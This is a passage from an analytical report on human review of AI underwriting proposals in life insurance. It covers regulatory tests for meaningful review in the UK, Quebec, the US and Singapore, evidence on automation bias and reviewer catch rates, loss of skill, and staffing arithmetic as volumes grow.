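The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens before anyone applies. Of the four arrangements that insurers call "human in the loop", only universal review can keep all of an insurer's decisions outside the rules on automation. Referring some cases to underwriters may take those cases outside the rules, but the rules still apply to the rest. Sampling policies after issue doesn't take any decisions outside the rules, because they have already taken effect.

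There may be an exception for simple rules. In the ICO's example, a business decides in advance which payment cards to take and its system accepts or rejects them, so a human made the decision. An insurer might argue that the same is true of its fixed underwriting rules. That argument is reasonable for a maximum age, but weaker for rules that combine an applicant's illnesses, medicines and weight into a price, because these resemble another of the ICO's examples, a lettings platform that assesses how risky a tenant is.

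The ICO's guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May, and Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, ministers can define by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement, so regulations may settle whether a short review by an underwriter qualifies.

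Before the Act, the regulator had already warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system's output and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" it (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). An underwriter may therefore agree with almost every output, provided the insurer can show that she examined the cases.

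### Quebec

Quebec's private-sector privacy act provides for human involvement after an automated decision has been made. Since September 2023, section 12.1 has applied to any business that uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing". The business must tell the person that the decision was made this way no later than when it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, what the reasons and main factors behind the decision were, and that she has the right to have errors in that information corrected. The business must give her a chance to submit her observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

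A Quebec insurer can let software decline an applicant, as long as it tells her and gives her access to someone who can change the result. The insurer handles her objection through its own reconsideration process. The EU, by contrast, generally prohibits automated decisions and requires a special ground for making them. Quebec's rule also covers approvals, although an applicant who got the price she wanted has little reason to ask for an explanation. The word "exclusively" in Quebec's rule raises the same problem as "solely" in the EU's. If an underwriter clicks through a list of proposals, the insurer may believe that it owes the applicant no notice, and she may never learn that software effectively decided her case.

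### The United States

The US has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, and states regulate insurance. The nearest thing to a common standard is the NAIC's December 2023 model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which more than twenty states have issued in some form. The bulletin states that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the bans on unfair discrimination, and that insurers should keep a written program for governing their AI systems.

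Under the bulletin, how strict an insurer's controls should be depends on several factors, including human involvement, the nature of the decision and the harm it could do to consumers. An insurer whose underwriters make every final decision may be able to justify lighter controls than one whose software decides alone, but the bulletin doesn't require either to have a person review each application. The NAIC's stricter wording about active review comes from its 2023 survey, where it was only an instruction for filling in the form.

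Twelve states took part in a 2026 pilot of the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Examiners can use this set of questionnaires to ask an insurer how widely it uses AI, how it governs its systems, which ones carry high risk and what data they use. An examiner could learn from the answers that nobody reviews certain declined applications and ask the company to justify that, but the questionnaires don't create a duty to review those applications.

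Colorado has binding rules specifically for life insurers. A 2021 statute prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models built on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly. Under Regulation 10-1-1, which first applied to life insurers in November 2023, a company that uses such data or models needs a governance framework with board oversight, an inventory of its models, testing for unfair discrimination and a process for handling consumers' complaints. These requirements apply to the program as a whole, so an insurer can comply while its software approves or declines individual applicants, if it governs and tests the software as required.

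New York's financial regulator took a similar approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. Insurers should be able to show that their systems don't discriminate unfairly, and they remain responsible for tools they buy. If an insurer declines an applicant or charges her more, it must notify her of the specific reasons and the sources of the information it used, and it may not withhold these because a supplier says its model is proprietary. Writing the notice might require a person to look into the case, but the letter does not require an underwriter to review the case before the decision.

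Some states require human review of individual cases in health insurance. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, even if software assisted the review. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually. These laws cover a health insurer's decision about whether to pay for treatment, not a life insurer's decision about whom to insure and at what price. If a state extended the same approach to life underwriting, a person would have to review each refusal, but insurers could still approve applications automatically.

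### Singapore and the international supervisors

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. It would expect a financial institution to identify where it uses AI, assess the risk of each use and apply matching controls, including human oversight. Life underwriting would presumably rank as high risk because of its effect on applicants. The institution would still decide how its people oversee the model. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it considers how well an institution follows them when assessing the institution's risk.

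The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards for insurance regulators, published an application paper on the supervision of AI in July 2025. Application papers explain how to apply existing standards and add no new requirements. This one bases the level of oversight on risk and leaves the insurer's board and senior management responsible. Supervisors can use it to ask who can intervene when a model goes wrong, but not to demand an underwriter's signature on each policy.

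### What makes a review meaningful

The texts that describe human involvement in any detail set similar tests, whether or not they require review of each case. The reviewer needs authority to change the result, competence to judge it, access to the evidence and time to consider it. The EU and UK texts are the most specific.

| Test | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
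| Authority | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Competence | Training, and an understanding of the system's capacities and limits | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
| Evidence | Ability to interpret the output correctly | Account taken of the relevant data and factors |
| Time | No minimum; deployers must provide "necessary support" | No minimum; review must come while the outcome can still change |

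Reviewers' authority to override the system has to exist in practice. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wants reviewers to be confident that their employer won't penalize them for using it. An insurer that demands a long justification for each override, but none for agreeing, gives its underwriters a reason to agree. Mike describes an "anti-rubber-stamping principle" in national case law, under which formal power to depart from the output would count for little if staff never felt able to use it.

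A competent reviewer understands both underwriting and the limitations of the system she is reviewing. An experienced underwriter knows how kidney disease affects mortality, but she may not know that the language model tends to omit findings from the last pages of a long file. The ICO's criteria and Article 14 both require knowledge of the system's limitations. This knowledge matters more as systems become harder to explain. UK law also requires companies to consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful.

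The evidence test is probably the hardest for insurers that use summaries. If the summary omits the early kidney disease and the underwriter sees nothing else, she can't take it into account, however skilled and independent she is. She needs access to the original records and a reason to open them when the summary leaves a question unanswered, though she doesn't necessarily have to read every page.

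No law or guidance sets a minimum review time per file. The ICO's timing criterion concerns when the review happens, so a ten-second review could satisfy it. But the other criteria imply some minimum, because an underwriter needs more than ten seconds to consider the relevant data in a thick medical file. A regulator could compare file lengths with review times and ask how underwriters assessed the evidence.

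The insurer would then have to prove that the human involvement was meaningful. In survey figures quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 percent of UK organizations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67 percent reported significant checking. The ICO nonetheless found that companies apply meaningful involvement inconsistently, and it wants them to record how the human took part in each decision. For an underwriter who agreed with the model, a useful record would show which documents she opened and why she accepted the proposed class. A log with only her name and the time she clicked "accept" would be evidence that her involvement was not meaningful.

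## Whether underwriters catch the model's errors

An underwriter can have the authority, competence, evidence and time that regulators ask for and still accept a wrong proposal. Nobody knows how often this happens in life insurance. No published experiment appears to have tested life underwriters with wrong model proposals and counted how many they corrected. *So, you think you can underwrite?* (Pui and Feddersen, 2022) observed that behavioral economists had studied the judgment of professionals from doctors to traders but paid less attention to underwriting. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine, lending and hiring.

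### A review, step by step

Suppose the 45-year-old applicant with high blood pressure also has the early kidney disease from the earlier example. One blood test in her doctor's records shows it, but the summary leaves the test out, and the system proposes the best class.

Insurers' systems differ, but the underwriter would typically open the case on a screen showing the proposed class, a short rationale, the summary and a link to the source records. In the workflow that Craven and colleagues describe, human review comes after software has collected the data, scored the risk and applied the rules.

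The underwriter first compares the summary with the application, the prescription history and any laboratory results on the screen. In this case they all agree, because the kidney result is missing and nothing else contradicts the summary. An experienced underwriter might still find the missing result, because she knows that high blood pressure and kidney disease often occur together. She would notice that the summary gives no kidney result and search the records for one. A colleague who checks only what the summary contains will find every statement correct and move on.

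Links to the source help underwriters catch facts that a language model misstates, but not facts it leaves out, because an omitted fact has no link. If the model misstates a blood pressure reading, a link lets the underwriter discover the mistake in seconds. Swiss Re's *Responsible AI* describes an assistant that uses the reinsurer's underwriting manual to answer questions and links to the relevant sections.

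She then compares the proposed class with the company's guidelines. Suppose the summary does mention the kidney result, but the system proposes the best class anyway. Everything she needs is on the screen, but she has already seen the proposal, and people tend to adjust too little from an answer they are given, which is called anchoring. She may decide that the result is mild enough to fit the proposed class. If she had seen only the result, she might have started from a worse class and looked for reasons to improve it.

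*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt her, from commission errors, in which she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Better access to the records may prevent omission errors, but commission errors need a different remedy because the person already has the contradicting evidence.

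Finally, the underwriter records her decision. In many systems she could accept the model's proposal with one click, while an override might require a reason code, a written explanation and perhaps a senior colleague's approval. The insurer can use the explanations to correct the model, but the extra work also gives an underwriter with a slight doubt a reason to accept the proposal. Asking for a short reason whether she accepts or overrides would remove this imbalance, but it would add a little work to every file, and underwriters might soon start pasting in the same sentence.

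After that, she usually hears nothing more about the case. If she missed the kidney disease, the claim may come 15 years later, after she has left the company.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

The catch rate is the share of wrong model proposals that the reviewer corrects. It does not measure how often the reviewer changes a proposal that was right. An insurer needs to know both rates, and will need them again if it later decides which cases to release from review.

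Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. An underwriter who corrects 30 of the 50 has a catch rate of 60 percent. If she also changes 10 of the 950 correct proposals, there are 30 wrong decisions after her review, down from the model's 50. If she instead changes 40 correct proposals, there are 60, more than if the insurer had accepted every proposal.

More generally, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes. For each file, review removes an average of *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *w*. It reduces the number of errors only if *c* / *w* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *w*, so a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors must wrongly change less than about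 3 percent of the correct proposals. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. The same reviewer, working in the same way, could therefore improve the results of a mediocre model and worsen those of its more accurate successor.

This calculation counts every error equally, but an insurer would not. For the insurer, catching one applicant it should decline can outweigh several cases in which an underwriter moved someone down a class without good reason. The applicants who were moved down would disagree, so an insurer should also look at the two kinds of error separately.

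Most insurers can easily measure how often underwriters agree with the model, but the agreement rate doesn't show the catch rate. The table shows two invented cases with 1,000 files each. For simplicity, both cases assume that the underwriter never changes a correct proposal.

| | Good model, attentive underwriter | Poor model, inattentive underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
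| Wrong proposals corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions issued | 0 | 80 |

To tell these cases apart, the insurer has to find out, independently of the reviewer, which proposals were wrong. It could have a second team underwrite a sample from scratch. It could also put test files with known answers into an underwriter's normal queue. Airports test security screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

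An insurer could build a test case from an old file on which several senior underwriters agree. It would delete the kidney result from the summary, leave it in the records and attach the class the model would have proposed without that result. Other test cases would carry correct proposals, to measure how often reviewers change them to wrong ones. Underwriters should know that the company plants cases, but not which ones. The system has to stop a planted file before it produces a policy or a letter to a real person.

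Tests with planted errors are more useful for judging a team than one person. If an underwriter catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. A team that catches 140 of 200 has the same rate, with an interval of roughly 63 to 76 percent. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. If the test consists of applicants with the wrong sex or an impossible weight, everyone will do well and the insurer will learn little about whether underwriters catch missing kidney results.

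### Experiments in medicine, hiring and credit

Researchers have run this kind of test on doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

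The second figure in each pair is in effect the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers caught. Even the best group missed more than half, although these were specialists looking at the original image rather than a summary. But in the main part of the study three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. No patient depended on the answers either, and real consequences could make reviewers more careful.

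Other medical studies found an effect in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below what participants achieved unaided. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify. A summary of a thick medical file is among the hardest AI outputs to verify without reading the whole file. Language models produce the effect too. *The unintended negative consequences* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using one showed automation bias in their diagnoses, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found signs of over-reliance when doctors received suggestions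 during a conversation with a simulated patient.

Evidence from actual care is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had simply copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

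The largest study in hiring and credit, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found something different. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they repaid money entrusted to them. These people served as the applicants. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of them and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

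One group of professionals decided without AI. A second group received grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had. If oversight worked as legislators hope, professionals with the generic AI would have corrected for its bias.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favored women. Those who used the fair AI did not show this preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians.

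Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The participants rejected much of the AI's advice without singling out the bad advice, so for an insurer, frequent overrides are no better evidence of careful review than frequent agreement.

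In another hiring experiment, however, reviewers adopted biased AI recommendations in up to 90 percent of scenarios, according to a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. That figure is for the most extreme condition, so the average was presumably lower. How far people follow a system evidently depends on the task, how the system presents its advice and what they think they know better, so an insurer can't rely on other people's studies to tell how often its own underwriters catch errors.

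### When errors are rare

A good underwriting model would make far fewer errors than the systems in these experiments, but reviewers would be more likely to miss each one, because people who search for something they seldom find become more likely to miss it. In a laboratory study that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did.

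The cause of this effect in picture searches probably applies to reading medical files too, though the size of the effect may well differ. Someone who has found nothing in the last 99 files expects to find nothing in the next one and stops looking sooner. If underwriters do this, a catch rate measured while a model was new and made many mistakes will overstate the rate after the insurer has improved the model.

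Planting test cases also changes how often the underwriter meets errors. If 1 percent of real proposals are wrong and the insurer plants two wrong ones in every 100 files, she meets about three times as many errors as before, and she may search harder. If she does, the insurer will measure a higher catch rate than it had before the tests began, but the improvement will be real for as long as the planting continues.

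### What review adds when the model judges better

Underwriters, whose decisions have so far been the standard for judging the model's errors, disagree with one another by more than their managers expect. In 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues gave the same cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer in another line of business. For each pair of underwriters, they divided the difference between the two premiums by the average of the two. Executives expected about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. The article gives the example of one underwriter asking for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

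Claims adjusters at the insurer differed by 43 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), concluded that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" assessing risk. He also described how a single person's judgments vary.

Life underwriters might do better, because their manuals tell them how much to add to normal mortality for a given disease, but the nearest evidence is not encouraging. In *Dating Death*, Xu (2019) studied the firms that estimate life expectancy for investors who buy existing life insurance policies. Their method resembles life underwriting. They start from normal mortality, add to it for illnesses and subtract from it for favorable facts. The four major US firms rarely agreed on a person's life expectancy, and a firm could be stricter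 than its competitors about one group of people and more lenient about another. Xu could not tell which firm was most accurate, because there were no comprehensive data on when the insured people died.

Bias adds to the inconsistency. Dave Rengachary, who heads US life underwriting at the reinsurer RGA, said that underwriting is "rife, unfortunately, with human bias", particularly in cases that arouse emotion (InsuranceNewsNet's *Rebranding the underwriting experience*). An underwriter's change to a model's proposal may therefore reflect who reviewed the case.

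AI systems are now better than many doctors at drawing conclusions from medical evidence. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent (Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026)). An earlier study in the same journal tested an OpenAI model on tasks that included real emergency department cases. The model matched and often outperformed doctors in diagnosis and decisions about care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

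Neither study tested underwriting. An underwriter usually knows the main diagnoses already and has to assign a risk class, which is a forecast about a group and can't be marked right or wrong the way a diagnosis can. The physicians in the Microsoft study were generalists, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases that hard. The evaluation was a simulation that did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and a hospital study is still to come. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a person who reads a medical file will understand it better than the software does.

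If the model is more accurate than the underwriter, adding human review may make decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024 and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as underwriting does.

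A medical trial from the same year illustrates the loss, because physicians gained almost nothing from access to a language model that outperformed them. Fifty physicians worked on written cases, half of them with the model. Those with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*).

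Lending offers the closest parallels to insurance. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment with car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2 percent higher profits than human underwriting and had 6.8 percent lower default rates. People and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex ones, human performance fell while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. Insurers usually assume that people do better on hard cases when they let software decide the easy applications and send the hard ones to people. They shouldn't take this for granted, though the lending result may not transfer to life insurance. Lenders soon learn who has stopped paying and can train a model on thousands of defaults, while an insurer may have seen few deaths from a given rare disease.

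*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) shows how much reviewers' accuracy depends on what they know. In its experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors decided on simplified versions of real loan applications. Some received no AI help, some saw the AI's exact risk score, and some saw only whether the score was above or below a cut-off. The applications contained no useful information about repayment that the AI had not already taken into account, so the best policy in this experiment was to follow the AI every time. With the exact score, participants were about 2 points more accurate than without help. With only a well-chosen cut-off, they were 6 points more accurate and also decided faster, but they were still about 6 points less accurate than if they had always followed the AI.

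An underwriter who rereads the same summary and forms her own opinion of the risk is in a similar position. She has no information that the model lacks, so her changes will mostly be noise. But if she can check the evidence itself, she can notice that a page belongs to another patient, that the scanner turned 1.1 into 11, or that the records stop two years before the application. She can also ask the doctor a question. Pacific Life Re's *Post issue sampling* describes a similar division of work, in which AI finds things that a tired underwriter overlooks in 200 pages, and underwriters notice context and small inconsistencies that AI misses.

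This suggests giving the reviewer a narrower task than deciding the case again. She would verify the facts, check that the proposal follows current guidelines, and change the class only for a reason she could point to in the file. She would make fewer wrong changes that way. However, she is expected to have real discretion under EU and UK law, so the insurer could advise her against changing the class over a mere difference of opinion but could not forbid it.

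### Losing the skill to check

The radiologists' results suggest that experience more than doubles the catch rate, from 20 to 46 percent. Underwriters gain experience by underwriting, and software is taking over some of that work.

Underwriters see the loss of expertise as a serious risk. In their study for RGA, Mohammed and colleagues found that participants, when asked about risk, worried more about AI succeeding than failing. They feared that software would take over the tasks beginners learn from, that expertise would fade, and that companies would depend on systems they did not fully understand. One participant wrote that "having everything analyzed and summarized for an underwriter erodes the profession's risk selection." These are opinions from people whose jobs are at stake, and they don't show that any skill has yet been lost.

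Reports from elsewhere in the industry are similar. The consulting firm PwC has observed in projects at life and commercial insurers that expertise tends to concentrate in small, experienced groups once automation takes over routine work (*AI and the insurance workforce*). A company that sells underwriting software published a June 2026 survey of 350 senior commercial property and casualty underwriters (Rosanes, 2026, *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*). The loss of senior judgment was the most common worry, with 44 percent listing it among their top three. Of those who used AI, 51 percent said its main contribution was saving time on administration, and only 21 percent said it had improved their decisions.

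The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help experienced doctors find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. In those unaided examinations, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the months after.

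The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day. It also measured how well doctors worked without the tool, which is not quite the reviewer's task. But an underwriter who searches the records for a missing kidney result is also working without help from the tool.

Reviewing every file does not by itself protect underwriters' skills. Underwriters still see all the files, including the simple ones that beginners learn from. But if the model supplies a summary and a proposed risk class with each file, beginners learn to agree with it without much practice in reading records or forming their own view. An insurer could have trainees underwrite some files from the source records before they see the model's output.

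Formal training can also help. In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of a Training Programme*, Maistry (2019) interviewed underwriters to learn how experienced ones recognize typical cases, then taught these patterns along with a set of simple rules. The study included 109 professional underwriters and 111 students, some of whom served as a control group. Training made decisions more accurate and consistent. The experiment did not involve AI, so it is unclear whether such training would also help underwriters catch more of a model's errors.

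### Proposed remedies

Swiss Re's *AI in Life & Health underwriting and claims* recommends building "productive friction" into the process instead of making it as smooth as possible. Its suggestions include structured challenge, in which the reviewer has to question the output in a set way, and having someone play devil's advocate. In the kidney case, the system might require the underwriter to name the strongest evidence against the proposed class before she can accept it. Looking for it would give her a reason to open the records.

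Nobody appears to have published a test of these measures on underwriters, but researchers have tested a similar idea on the general public. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Those who had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice or ask for it relied on wrong advice less than those who simply received the advice with an explanation. Participants also disliked the designs that most reduced this reliance. Underwriters with a full queue would probably dislike them too, since the extra steps would leave less time to review each file.

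Explanations are the more popular remedy but seem to be the weaker one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that showing reasons for an output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A fluent rationale for the best class may reassure an underwriter because it covers everything except the applicant's kidney problem. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, another team reports its finding that people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The team also describes cases in which oversight worked, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

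Feedback is more likely to help, because reviewers otherwise can't find out what they miss. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were correct, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Planted cases would provide this data within days instead of the decades that claims would take.

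An insurer could test any of these remedies on its own staff at modest cost. For example, it could randomly assign underwriters to a screen that shows the proposed class immediately or one that shows it only after they have entered their own. Both groups would review the same planted files, some with wrong proposals and some with correct ones. With 200 wrong proposals in each group, a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent would be large enough to distinguish from chance. The insurer could use the correct proposals to check whether underwriters using the delayed screen also replaced more correct proposals with wrong decisions.

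## Time per file as volume grows

If an underwriter has to decide before she sees the model's proposal, or search for evidence against it, every file takes her longer. An insurer that reviews every decision has only so many underwriting hours to spend, and each new application uses some of them. The basic arithmetic is:

*underwriters needed = files per year × hours per file ÷ working hours per underwriter per year*

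If each review takes 30 minutes, an insurer with 100,000 files a year, slightly fewer than the average company in Gen Re's survey received, needs 50,000 hours of review. That is about 33 underwriters if each has 1,500 hours a year for files. If volume triples and the staff doesn't grow, the same hours have to cover 300,000 files, and the time available for each falls to 10 minutes even if nobody decides to shorten reviews.

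An insurer can report an accurate average review time that doesn't show how little time simple files get. Suppose a tenth of all applicants have complicated histories that take 90 minutes to review, however busy the office is. At 100,000 files, those cases use 15,000 hours and leave about 23 minutes for each of the others. At 300,000 files, they use 45,000 hours and leave just over one minute for each of the others, though the average across all files is 10 minutes.

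To keep reviews at 30 minutes, the insurer would need about 67 more underwriters. The median US underwriter earned $81,370 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so their salaries would total about $5.5 million a year. That is around $18 per application, before benefits, offices and training, and is small compared with the $1,000 a year in expected claims in the earlier illustration.

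Finding the people may be harder than paying them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 97,600 underwriters at US insurance carriers and related firms in 2025, across all lines of insurance, not just life. It expects the number of underwriters in all industries to fall by 4,800, or 4 percent, by 2035, with about 6,800 openings a year. Since jobs are shrinking, those openings must come from people who retire or move to other work. Over ten years they add up to more than half of the roughly 120,000 underwriters that the projection implies for all industries. One insurer could still hire 67 people, but many insurers could not triple their staff at once. New underwriters also take up experienced colleagues' time while they learn.

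### How much time software can save

Most insurers hope software will make up the difference. When Pacific Life asked underwriting executives about AI's most positive impact, 40 percent chose faster decisions, 35 percent chose better use of medical and outside data, and just under 6 percent chose better risk selection.

Much of the time saved comes from clerical work. RGA's *How AI Provides Real Solutions to Today's Underwriting Challenges* (2025) describes an underwriter who gathers an exam report, a prescription history, a driving record and a doctor's statement, each in a different format, and retypes parts of them into another system. RGA sells underwriting software, so it has an interest in describing the work this way, but few people would argue that retyping improves a decision.

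If *s* is the clerical share of a review and software removes all of it, an underwriter can handle 1 / (1 − *s*) times as many files. Her capacity doubles if half the work is clerical. Handling ten times as many files would require 90 percent of the work to be clerical, and handling thirty times as many would require almost 97 percent. If the insurer still reviews every file, a 30-minute review shrinks to three minutes when each underwriter has ten times as many files, and to one minute when she has thirty times as many.

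Whether judgment suffers depends on how the underwriter divided the 30 minutes before. Suppose she spent 18 minutes assembling the file and 12 minutes judging it. Software that did all the assembly would let her handle two and a half times as many files and still spend 12 minutes judging each one. If her employer expects ten times as many, she has three minutes per file, nine fewer than she used to spend thinking about the applicant. An insurer can find its own limit by timing both tasks before it introduces the software.

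Clerical work and judgment also overlap more than this suggests. RGA lists "eyeballing hundreds of pages of medical files" among the tedious manual tasks, but in the earlier kidney example, the underwriter could find the test result missing from the summary by reading those pages. If she needs six minutes to check the summary against the records, a file takes 18 minutes instead of 12, and the software multiplies her capacity by 1.7 instead of 2.5.

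Some files can be reviewed in three minutes. A healthy 30-year-old with no prescriptions and a short medical record gives an underwriter little to judge. A tenfold increase is believable for a product that attracts mostly such applicants, but an insurer would also release their files from review most readily. For other files, Pacific Life's chief underwriter, Susan Ghalili, seems about right that AI is "accelerating the process, not redefining the profession" (Pacific Life).

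The time an insurer takes to issue a policy doesn't show how long an underwriter spends on the file, because for most of that time the application is waiting for a doctor's office, a laboratory, the applicant or an underwriter who is busy with other files. RGA cites research by the consulting firm Celent in which full automation cut the average time to issue a policy from 33 days to 12.5. Thirty minutes of an underwriter's work is less than a tenth of one percent of 33 days.

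### Why queues lengthen before staff are fully busy

Only the last of those waits depends directly on the number of underwriters, and it grows faster than the workload. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, files arrive at random, one underwriter reviews them in order, and some take much longer than others. If she is busy for a share *ρ* of her time, a file waits on average *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) review times before she opens it. That is 4 review times when she is busy 80 percent of the time and 19 when she is busy 95 percent. At the higher load, she handles about a fifth more files, and the average wait is nearly five times as long.

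The cause is uneven demand. On a quiet morning, the reviewer can't work on files that will arrive in the afternoon, so she loses that time. After a busy spell, she needs spare time to clear the backlog, and she has very little if she is busy 95 percent of the time.

Files wait much less when a team shares one queue, because each file goes to the first underwriter who is free. The table applies the standard formulas to reviews that average 30 minutes and gives waits in working time.

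| Share of time busy | Average wait, one underwriter | Average wait, 33 underwriters sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours | Under 1 minute |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 49.5 hours | 1 hour 25 minutes |

Insurers lose part of this advantage when they restrict who may decide certain cases. If only two people can approve policies above $5 million, those applications wait for one of the two, however large the department is.

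Sharing work among underwriters doesn't help once the work exceeds their available hours. Thirty-three underwriters have 49,500 hours, slightly less than 100,000 files require, so their backlog would grow as long as volume stayed the same. The capacity formula therefore gives a minimum staffing level. The insurer needs 35 underwriters to reduce the load to 95 percent of capacity, and 42 to reduce it to about 80 percent. If it has just enough staff for 100,000 files and receives 110,000, it ends the year with 10,000 unread files, or about five weeks' work.

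The underwriters would probably speed up before that happened. Suppose the lone underwriter at 95 percent load cuts her reviews from 30 minutes to 25. Her load falls to 79 percent, and the average wait drops from 9.5 hours to about 1.6. A manager can see that improvement the same week, and so can the agents who had complained about delays. The insurer won't see any loss from the shorter reviews unless it measures how many errors she catches. It can therefore keep meeting its promised turnaround times through a long period of growth while its reviews become steadily less thorough.

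### More applications, more outputs, more models

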